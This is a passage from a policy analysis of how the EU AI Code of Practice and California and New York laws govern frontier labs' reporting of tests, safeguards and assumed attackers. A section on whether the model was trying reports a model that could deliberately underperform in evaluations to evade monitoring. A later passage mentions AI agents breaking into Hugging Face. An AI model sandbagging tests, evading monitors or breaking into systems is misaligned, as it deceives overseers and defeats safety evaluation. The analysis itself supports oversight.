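The term "fully elicited" leaves some room for evasion because it doesn't literally mean "with the safeguards off". A developer could try clever prompts on the protected model and call the result full elicitation, but other parts of the Code make this reading hard to defend. According to the glossary, elicitation should let testers measure the full range of a model's capabilities. Appendix 3.4 requires enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability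 estimates", so such refusals count as errors in a capability test even if they are desirable in the product. Signatories must also show how scores compare across model versions and evaluation settings, so a developer that ran a relevant test with and without safeguards could not report only the lower score.

Officials can check some of this for themselves. Signatories must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Suppose the developer in the example submitted the score of 3 without mentioning that the safeguards were on. They cost the novice 19 tasks. If the samples were five whole tasks and each of those 19 contained a visible refusal, the chance of drawing five tasks without one would be

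(21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 3%.

An official who read the samples would have about a 97% chance of noticing that a safeguard was on.

The signatory must also describe all its safety measures, their limitations, and how they satisfy Measure 5.1, which requires them to be sufficiently robust against attacks such as fine-tuning and *jailbreaking* (getting past a model's protections with specially written prompts), given how the signatory releases the model. This would be especially demanding for a signatory that released the model's weights, because it would have to explain why its safeguards were robust enough against people who could try to train the model to stop refusing requests.

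Under Appendix 3.3, the more a finding of acceptable risk depends on particular safeguards, the more thoroughly signatories must test them, including under attack. They must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether people have got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Although the Code's text is fairly demanding, GovAI made reporting on how well safeguards resist biological misuse one of its five priorities, which suggests that its experts thought current reporting was too thin.

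### When the justification would stop holding

Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. It must describe the safety margin, which should allow for weak elicitation and for attackers who get around the safeguards. The signatory must also state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold.

This clause may be the Code's best means of bringing out assumptions, because a developer that lists what would undermine its conclusion also lists what it relies on. If it writes "this would no longer hold if someone published a reliable jailbreak", it is assuming that nobody has one. If it mentions theft of the weights, officials can check the Security Goal to see which thieves the developer has prepared for. If it writes "this would no longer hold if trained virologists began using the model for weapons work", it shows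 that it based its rating on novices.

A developer could also meet the requirement with a much vaguer condition, such as "if our safeguards become materially less effective", which leaves out which safeguards matter and whom they are supposed to stop. The AI Office could ask for a more specific condition and cite the words "detailed justification" in support.

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. One such ground is that a condition it listed has come about. For example, if the signatory had assumed that nobody would connect the model to laboratory equipment, a customer who did so could trigger an update. Other grounds include new tools that change what the model can do, a change in how people use it, a serious incident or near miss, and better test methods that cast doubt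 on the old results.

The Code gives signatories a "reasonable amount of time" to make most updates. Once a signatory has approved an update internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. If the signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before it releases the change. Loosening a filter would probably count as such a change if the old justification relied on that filter, because the Code's glossary treats versions with different safeguards as different versions of the model. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model's capabilities and behavior have not changed or they will release a more capable model within a month.

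A signatory that uses the 15-day extension for a Model Report must send an interim report containing the justification, the conditions that would undermine it, and any material changes the model makes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to include the test results, the account of elicitation or the Security Goal. For up to three weeks after a model goes on sale, the AI Office may therefore have the developer's reasons for calling it safe without the evidence needed to check them.

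### The example as a Model Report

Suppose the developer in the invented example signs the Code. The table shows what it would have to tell the AI Office and what it would have to include in any public summary it published.

| Fact | Model Report | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| The novice completed 3 tasks on the public app with the safeguards on | Required as a relevant result | "Low risk" might be enough |
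| The same novice completed 22 with the safeguards off | Required for the comparison with the fully elicited model | Not clearly required |
| A skilled team with fine-tuned weights completed 27 | Required if the developer ran this test | Not clearly required |
| A novice with only a search engine could complete 2 | Required if the developer measured this baseline | Not clearly required |
| The developer expects nobody to steal the weights | Should emerge from the Security Goal and the conditions that would undermine the justification | A general description of security might be enough |
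| The developer expects only novices to misuse the app | May emerge from the risk modeling | Not clearly required |

The developer could not easily skip the skilled team's test. Appendix 3.2 gives fine-tuning as an example of state-of-the-art elicitation, so a model that scored 22 without fine-tuning might not count as "fully elicited". The Code does not require the developer to test whether the team's extra tasks came from its expertise or its access, although the glossary mentions controlling for confounding variables as one way to show that a test is valid.

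The Code would probably also require the developer to add the original table's missing row, which covers a skilled team attacking the public app with the safeguards on. Because the low rating depends on those safeguards, Appendix 3.3 calls for a thorough test of whether a capable attacker can get past them. If the skilled team got past them and then completed 20 tasks, the developer would have to report the result and would struggle to justify calling the risk low.

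The example is simpler than many real tests because a person attempts the tasks. In an automated test, software sends questions to the model and scores the answers, so the procedure alone does not show whether the score represents a novice or an expert. Officials would have to rely on the risk modeling to learn whom the developer had in mind. The Code gives less guidance on how much detail to include there than in any other part of the report.

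### What the public and the AI Office can see

The public may see very little of this, because signatories make the first judgment about whether a public summary is "necessary" under Measure 10.2. The drafters probably did not expect publication every time, since they made it conditional. One could still argue that publication is nearly always necessary, because outside researchers often find flaws that a developer missed.

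A published summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and of the safety and security measures. A developer might satisfy this by writing that it found the biological risk acceptable, trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, and protects the weights against theft. The reader still wouldn't know whether those safeguards were on during the tests. Signatories may also remove material that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike developers under the state laws, they don't have to say what kind of information they removed.

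The AI Office can ask for more than the Model Report contains. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and their reasons for choosing particular methods. If a Model Report said only "low-resource actors", officials could request the underlying records.

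This partly answers a criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026). The article argues that developers make important choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The criticism goes too far for signatories, because their frameworks must describe and justify the criteria by which they judge a risk acceptable, which is largely a definition of "safe", and the AI Office can request a record of other key decisions. But Martino Lena is right that a developer can send a complete Model Report without presenting most of these choices as choices. Officials may then never ask about some decisions because they don't know they were made.

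### Smaller companies and familiar models

Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", may give less detail in their Model Reports "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". The Code doesn't specify which details they may shorten. Stating that the safeguards were off during a test takes one line, so a lack of staff would seldom justify omitting it. A long account of risk modeling takes much more work, and it is where a report is most likely to describe the assumed attacker. The allowance could therefore further weaken disclosure of the assumed attacker, which is already the weakest disclosure under the Code.

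A different relief applies to models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. Appendix 2 sets three conditions for each systemic risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different risk scenario.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor improvement that does not materially increase the risk.
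- The developer knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

A developer whose model meets these conditions doesn't need outside evaluators, six-monthly updates or a public summary, but still has to send the AI Office a Model Report explaining how the model qualifies.

The conditions are sensible but limited. A model with the same abilities as its predecessor but weaker filters would probably fail the third condition, and a developer that began offering downloadable weights would probably face a new scenario under the first. But the new model's assessment can still rely on assumptions made for the old one. If the earlier assessment considered only novices, equal benchmark scores would not correct that.

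The AI Office may not have a record of the earlier assumptions. A model can serve as a safe reference if its developer released it before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025, when no Model Reports existed. The developer must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but it need not have put that model through the Code's full assessment. This loophole should matter less each year for the most capable models, which will easily outscore anything from before July 2025, but it could remain useful for smaller and cheaper ones.

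### Templates and guidance

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the AI Office had issued a template for the contents of Model Reports. On its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the European Commission tells developers to submit the reports through EU SEND, a secure online platform, and offers technical guidance on using it, but lists no form for their contents. On its page for the Code, the Commission provides a fill-in form for the transparency chapter but only the text of the safety and security chapter.

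The Commission has produced templates and guidance for related duties. In November 2025 it published a form for reporting serious incidents, whose fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist on who in a company should be responsible for managing risk. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office reported on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

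Signatories also discuss the Code with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. Its third meeting covered risk forecasting and harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the group discussed monitoring models after release and clauses that let a developer take more risk if a competitor does. Neither account mentions a format for Model Reports.

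GovAI provides the best evidence that there was still no common format in October. It found that developers' biological risk evaluations were hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differed, and it recommended a standardized format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks. It said some of its nine recommendations depended on further action by the AI Office, such as new guidance or a revised Code.

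Others have tried to fill the gap unofficially. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* offers criteria for judging the part of the report that describes how a developer intends its model to behave. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, includes a section on the contents of Model Reports. Neither document binds a signatory or the AI Office.

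Officials may have given companies more specific instructions in private. The Commission expects developers to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff, and on 24 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these requests show some of what the Office expects from developers.

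The AI Office could issue a template without waiting for a new Code, because under the recitals signatories should already interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance. A template with separate boxes for the assumed attacker, access conditions and safeguard status would mostly organize information that Measure 7.3 already covers. The attacker box would be the most open to challenge. The European Commission says the Code adds no obligations to those in the AI Act, and a signatory could object that the template does. The Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by July 2027.

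## What do reports published under these laws disclose?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish far more about their tests than the state laws require. In documents released two days apart in September 2026, both companies often specify which safeguards were on. However, in their main findings, they describe the assumed attacker's skill in only a few words and omit the attacker's money and time. Both companies published such documents long before they had to, and two cases are too few to establish how common any practice is. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may disclose much more or much less.

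### Two system cards from the same week

A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organizations can use it directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September.

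The table covers the main biological and cyber findings. A "helpful-only" model is a version without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests.

| Finding | Attacker | Access and tools | Safeguards in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: the model could help make a known chemical or biological weapon, but falls short of the threshold for novel ones | "someone with a basic technical background"; for novel weapons, someone who lacks "rare expert talent" | Mythos 5.1 | "no safeguards" in one passage, "more permissive safeguards" in another |
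| Anthropic: the model has the strongest cyber capabilities of any it has released | None in the summary | Mythos 5.1, on tests of finding and exploiting software flaws | As above |
| OpenAI: High capability in biology | "novice" | Four sets of questions about laboratory work | Refusal training on, with a second score that adjusts for refusals |
| OpenAI: below Critical capability in biology | "an expert", or the model working alone | Prediction tasks, some with programming tools and web search | Results for a helpful-only version on three of four current tests |
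| OpenAI: Critical capability in cybersecurity | The model itself, "without human intervention" | In one test, source code, patches and debugging tools | Not mentioned in the description of that test |

Either card tells a reader much more than the 29-word summary that might satisfy the state laws. Anthropic's runs to more than 200 pages.

### How precisely the companies describe attackers

Anthropic's card describes the attacker as "someone with a basic technical background", and OpenAI's card describes a "novice". A recent chemistry graduate fits Anthropic's description, but OpenAI might not count that graduate as a novice. Neither phrase specifies how long the attacker works, how much money they have, or whether they have a laboratory, so readers can't tell whether the findings would change if the attacker had six months and a well-equipped lab. The EU Code is much more exact about the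 people who might steal a model.

Anthropic has been more informative about other models. Its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 judged that the model did not cross the company's threshold for novel weapons, but added that the "unsafeguarded" model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This tells readers which attackers Anthropic considered and whether safeguards were in place, which changes how worried they should be about a model that is officially below the threshold.

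In its card for Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic assessed two kinds of attacker separately, which disclosed an uncertainty that a single rating of "limited" would have hidden. It judged that the model gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people "with existing expertise".

On cybersecurity, OpenAI writes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This finding fits the state laws' focus on cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. It is less informative about a skilled hacker who guides each step, although a model this capable would presumably help that hacker too.

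Anthropic's summary of its cyber results mostly compares models with one another. For example, Mythos 5.1 does better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card. A ranking like this shows that the models are improving, but it doesn't show who could now carry out an attack that they couldn't before.

### What "no safeguards" means

Anthropic promises that each section of its card identifies the configuration it tested. Neither state's list mentions this kind of disclosure, though it makes the results much easier to interpret. But the labels are ambiguous. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" when it explains its choice of test model, and as having "more permissive safeguards" in the executive summary. It also mentions a separate helpful-only version without any safeguards. In tests of AI agents, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests about as often as other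 recent Claude models, so its refusal training was evidently still working.

"No safeguards" most likely refers to the extra filters on biology and cybersecurity. If so, a score for Mythos might understate what a thief could do after fine-tuning the stolen weights to stop the refusals. Anthropic can distinguish these filters from harmlessness training, because it gives outside evaluators versions "with harmlessness training, without it, or both".

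OpenAI often specifies which protections were active during a test. It ran its main jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers (automated filters) and other protections used in its products, and it warns that these tests measure only one layer of its defenses. It tested responses to users under 18 with the protections for that age group turned on. A reader who compared the two sets of results without these notes could easily misjudge which risks OpenAI handles better.

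SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much the layers of safeguards matter in OpenAI's next model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reports testing several variants of the model. Some had every production safeguard, one had its biological classifiers off but kept its refusal training, and another had neither kind of protection.

SecureBio asked variants of OpenAI's model for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders of genetic material. The variants with full safeguards always refused. An early variant with only the classifiers turned off rarely refused, which meant that the model's training provided little protection on this task. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have seen every request refused both before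 and after the fix, and its test would not have revealed the weakness in the model's training.

SecureBio also disclosed that it received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, which gave it 15 working days. It had the updated versions for only the last five of those days. Readers can compare this period with the EU Code's 20-day benchmark, although OpenAI's own staff may have tested for longer.

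In a single sentence of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discloses that it switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", such as in public deployment. Both models solved the test, which used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Without that disclosure, readers might have concluded that any member of the public could use either model to break into a company.

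### How refusals can hide what a model knows

OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. A refusal that the model was trained to give can look like a wrong answer, so OpenAI published two scores for each test, the second of which counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Plain score | Refusals counted as correct |
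|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On the plain scores, Astra passes two of the four thresholds. With the adjustment it passes three, and OpenAI reports three.

The outcome depends on the test of tacit knowledge, which has 60 questions. A score of 63.33% corresponds to 38 correct answers, and 90% to 54. The 16 answers that make up the difference were refusals or "safe completions", in which the model holds back part of an answer. To reach the threshold of 48, Astra would have needed to know at least 10 of those 16 answers. OpenAI can't tell from this test whether it did, so it cautiously assumes that Astra knew all 16.

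Another way to adjust for refusals is to leave those questions out, as SecureBio did for several of its own scores in the same card. On the tacit knowledge test, this would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. The same answers could therefore be scored as 63%, 86% or 90%. All three scores are defensible, but anyone comparing two developers would need to know which method each had used.

Under OpenAI's method, training a model to refuse more often can also raise its adjusted score, even if the model has learned nothing more about biology. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in some of Astra's scores to safety training. A reader who saw only the adjusted scores might have thought Astra was much more dangerous than its predecessor.

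Removing the refusals made little difference in OpenAI's tests for the higher, Critical threshold. On a task predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On a task about how coronaviruses enter cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. These tasks ask for numerical predictions from laboratory data, so they may have triggered few refusals. A general statement that safeguards were on would have quite different implications for these scores than for those on the tacit knowledge test.

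Whether safeguards were on matters even less for ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's cyber tests. Astra scored 100%, so no safeguard can have lowered the result. OpenAI describes the test's tools in detail but does not mention safeguards. The model's access matters much more. For each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the model received the source code, a description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it and the usual debugging tools, and it had five attempts. An attacker would be in a similar position when studying a published fix to target people who haven't installed it yet. That is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

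OpenAI also warns that some of these flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one case the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. It also had experts test Astra against well-protected browsers and operating systems before concluding that the model met the Critical threshold.

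### Whether the model was trying

All these scores also depend on the assumption that the model performed as well as it could. A finding that a model falls below a threshold is weaker if the model could hide its abilities. OpenAI reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. The company notes that this evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that in its alignment tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

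In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this problem more seriously than OpenAI does. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. Its scores on the lower-level biology tests also fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worries that it may have been underperforming on purpose. He offers no direct evidence and says the worry is a general one. If a model did underperform on purpose, its developer could report the attacker, the access and the safeguards accurately and still publish a misleadingly low score.

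### Thresholds that bind and thresholds that can move

Large developers must follow their own frontier AI frameworks, so the wording of a threshold can become binding. But readers can't always easily tell which document contains the binding wording.

Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it calls "our compliance framework for applicable regimes", including California's law and the EU Code. Anthropic says it tested Mythos 5.1 as outlined in both documents, but it presents the weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, in the chapter on the voluntary policy. California's duty to comply would probably not cover a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

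Anthropic also changes its voluntary policy often, and issued four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026. In the last, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The following month it placed Mythos 5 below that threshold, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. Results from April and June therefore use different thresholds, though the timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to help the model pass. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so a careful reader can find the change.

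OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model has High capability if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It has Critical capability if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. In cybersecurity, one way to reach Critical is to develop working exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI does not define "many".

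These definitions identify an attacker, at least roughly, but the numbers used to decide whether a model has met them are less settled. OpenAI calls its test thresholds "indicative", describes several as preliminary, and based some of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more. That is sensible while the tests are new, but a company could make a threshold harder to reach without changing its framework, by raising the required score in its next card.

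California has not yet decided how much detail to expect in frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to carrying out SB 53, lists this among the choices the state faces at the start of implementation. Singer and colleagues see the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. On that view, even a lawful framework misses an opportunity to provide such evidence if it doesn't describe the attacker it assumes.

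### Which law each document serves

Anthropic names the laws that its compliance framework is meant to satisfy. Its card also includes several of the basic items on the states' lists: a link to a support page for contacting the company, a statement that the model is multilingual and produces only text, and a reference to a policy on prohibited uses. In the safety overview that opens its card, OpenAI explains its decisions in terms of its Preparedness Framework and names no statute.

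A card written for several legal systems can include material that one of them does not require. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people as targets. The EU Code covers this kind of manipulation, but the states' definition of catastrophic risk does not, so California's law does not require Anthropic to report this risk.

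Neither company titled its system card as the public summary of an EU Model Report, but the cards could serve as summaries because the Code calls only for high-level descriptions. Outsiders can't tell from a card's title whether the company considered a summary necessary, or whether the AI Office received the same account of the company's tests as the public.

### Redactions and facts in other documents

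Anthropic also publishes periodic reports on its models as a group. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is a redacted version and has a subsection on the scope of the redactions. Some outsiders see more than the public does. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February report, lists the evidence its evaluators used, including a version of a report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public copy.

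METR also received a separate, nonpublic document containing an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and details of a staff survey. Evidence in a separate document leaves no visible gap in the public report, so most readers would not have known this document existed if METR had not described it.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the filters on chemical and biological weapons were off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. Most press coverage led with Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, but The Next Web considered the missing filters more serious.

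This concerns actual use of the models rather than a test. A risk assessment might correctly report that the filters stop a novice on the public app, yet overlook a large group who reach the model another way. Neither state's list of required contents clearly covers such a fact. Anthropic did publish it, but outside the system card, in a document that someone checking a particular model's safeguards might not read.

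OpenAI has also disclosed facts before the state laws would require any public report. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and that it had reached this conclusion the night before. In a later post, still before the launch, it explained that only a group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

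### Whether the laws caused these disclosures

Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted safety frameworks more than two years before California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, and OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework that December. SB 53 therefore does not account for everything in their 2026 system cards.

The best record of earlier practice is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (July 2025). Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft, and for most measures they found passages from at least five companies. They published the paper before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied and before Newsom signed SB 53.

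This shows that much of what the Code asks for was already familiar to the industry, though not that the companies were already doing all of it. A single sentence could count as a relevant passage, and if five of the dozen or more companies had one, over half could have had none. Stelling and colleagues also warn that their comparison is not an assessment of legal compliance.

Events since then make the laws' effect harder to isolate. The models became much more capable, so there was more risk to report, and there were serious incidents. Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain, and OpenAI described internal controls it had introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Both companies might have published this information even if no law had required it.

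Anthropic's compliance framework, which exists to meet these laws, is the clearest sign of their influence. Anthropic now describes its use of outside evaluators as part of that framework. The laws are less likely to have directly caused the disclosures about safeguards, which none of them clearly requires developers to publish. The laws could still have an indirect effect, because a company that has already worked out for the AI Office how the risks compare with and without safeguards can publish that comparison with little extra work.

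Even if the laws added nothing to these two cards, they might make it harder for the companies to disclose less later. Anthropic promises in its voluntary policy that its Risk Reports will discuss threat models as well as capabilities. It can drop that promise at any time, but if it put the same promise in its compliance framework, it would have to publish and justify removing it. Reports from companies that published little before 2026 would better show whether the laws increase disclosure, because any new detail would be harder to attribute to the company's existing practice.

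## Can California or New York penalise an omitted assumption?

California and New York could possibly penalise an omitted assumption, but neither state's statute lists the omission itself as a ground for a fine. An attorney general would have to fit it under one of the listed grounds, and no court is publicly known to have considered how to do that.

Suppose the developer in the invented example writes in its transparency report that the weapons risk is "low". It knows that a novice completed 3 of 40 tasks on the public app and 22 with the safeguards off, but it publishes neither score and doesn't mention that the rating depends on the safeguards. The attorney general could argue that the report is not a "compliant" document, that "low risk" is a misleading statement, or that the developer broke its own framework. The second argument is the strongest on these facts, because safeguard status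 is not on either state's list of required contents and the developer may never have promised to disclose it. If its framework does contain a precise promise to disclose it, a breach would be easier to prove than a misleading statement.

### What a violation costs

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, depending on severity, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Only the attorneys general can sue for these penalties, so a researcher who relied on a misleading report would have to persuade one of them to act.

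The fines are small relative to a large developer's annual revenue, which is more than $500 million. A $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of that. The total could be higher if a court counted one omission as several violations. If the missing safeguard status made the report non-compliant, made a statement misleading and breached the framework, the maximum might be $3 million in California and $7 million in New York ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two). But neither statute explains how to count violations, and a court might well treat these as a single violation.

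California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the fines apply only to large ones. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a frontier model, publish a plainly false claim about its safety, and face no fine under SB 53. Smaller developers don't have to summarize their risk assessments, so a false claim from one of them would probably appear in a blog post or a sales pitch.

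The attorney general might sue such a company under another law, since the duties in SB 53 are "cumulative" with those under other laws. One option is California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that break other statutes. The company would no doubt reply that the legislature chose to exempt it from fines and that a court shouldn't reverse that choice.

### Whether the report is "compliant"

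California and New York can both fine a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". This clearly covers a developer that publishes no report or leaves out a required item, such as the involvement of outside evaluators. It is hard to apply to a report that doesn't state a safeguard's status, because a very short summary can probably satisfy the list of required items.

The attorney general's best support is a clause in SB 53 that requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". The legislature's findings call for standardized and objective reporting, so the attorney general could argue that a summary of results must include any condition that would change them sevenfold, as switching off the safeguards does in the example. The developer would answer that even a liberal reading can't add a twelfth item to a list of eleven, especially when the same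 section makes best-practice disclosures optional. The developer would probably win, partly because courts are reluctant to fine anyone for breaching a duty that the text did not make clear.

In New York, this argument would become the easiest of the three if the state's new AI office made a valid rule requiring every summary to state safeguard status. A report that omitted it would then be non-compliant on its face.

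### Silence and half-truths

California forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban applies to blog posts and interviews as well as transparency reports. A New York court would apply that state's own rule on statements, in section 1421(4).

The example is difficult because the developer made a statement and also left something out. American securities law has a well-developed way of separating the two. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulfur fuel oil. A United Nations agency had adopted a rule that would sharply limit sulfur in shipping fuel. Investors complained that the company had not discussed this threat to its business in its public filings, as they argued a separate regulation required.

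The Court unanimously held that a "pure omission" does not violate the anti-fraud rule the investors had sued under, even if some other regulation required disclosure. A half-truth, which is an accurate statement that misleads because it leaves out an important qualification, can violate the rule. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but makes a pure omission if he says nothing about it.

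*Macquarie* concerns securities fraud and does not bind a court interpreting either state's AI law. The rule in that case also expressly forbids leaving out facts needed to keep a statement from misleading, whereas California's ban refers only to a misleading "statement". But a half-truth is ordinarily understood to be a misleading statement, so the distinction between half-truths and pure omissions should carry over. In the example, the answer therefore depends on the wording.

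| What the developer publishes | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Nothing about weapons risk | Silence, so not a misleading statement, although the missing summary would make the report non-compliant |
| "The weapons risk is low" | Arguably a half-truth, because a reader may think the model lacks dangerous knowledge |
| "With our safeguards on, the weapons risk is low" | Not misleading about safeguards, though it still omits the assumed attacker |
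| "The model cannot help a novice make a weapon" | Probably false, given the score of 22 |

The developer's best defense of the second wording is that "low" describes the risk from the product people can use, with its safeguards on. Many readers would understand it that way. However, the statutory definition of catastrophic risk also covers how a developer stores a model, so readers who know the law could expect the rating to account for stolen weights. The developer might reply that it considered theft and thought it very unlikely. Its conclusion could then be honest but still rest on an assumption that readers could not assess.

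The developer could also argue that "low" is an opinion and can't be false if the developer sincerely holds it. The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of this argument for securities in *Omnicare* (2015). It held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker omits facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A reader of "low risk" might reasonably assume that the developer had no result strongly suggesting otherwise, but this developer had a score of 22.

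The omission must also be material, a term California's statute does not define. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a court could adapt that test by asking whether a reasonable reader of risk reports would. The safeguards in the example cut the novice's score by 19 tasks, so omitting their status would easily be material. If a test triggered few refusals and the model scored about the same with or without safeguards, the omission might be immaterial.

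### Good faith and reasonableness

California's ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". Good faith depends on what the developer's staff honestly believed. A statement is reasonable if a sensible developer with the same information could have made it.

If emails showed that a manager deleted the score of 22 to make the model look safer, the exception would not apply because the developer had not acted in good faith. A more likely case is a developer that knew the score but assumed everyone would read "low" as a rating of the finished product. It would probably have acted in good faith, so the dispute would be over reasonableness. The attorney general could point out that Anthropic and OpenAI often specify which safeguards were on in their tests, so a competent developer should know that readers need this information. The developer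 could cite the clause that encourages best practice without requiring it.

A developer that never tested its model without safeguards is harder to judge. It has no unfavourable result to hide, so its good faith may be easier to defend than that of a more careful competitor. If good faith were the only requirement, developers could benefit from not testing. The reasonableness requirement limits this problem, because an official can ask whether it was sensible to call the risk low without finding out what would happen if the safeguards failed.

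The exception applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements. A developer can't use it to excuse a non-compliant report or a breach of its framework, though an honest mistake would presumably count as less severe and bring a smaller fine.

### Breaking one's own framework

A framework breach is easier for an attorney general to prove. The official compares what the developer promised with what it did, and does not have to prove what readers understood or that the missing fact was material.

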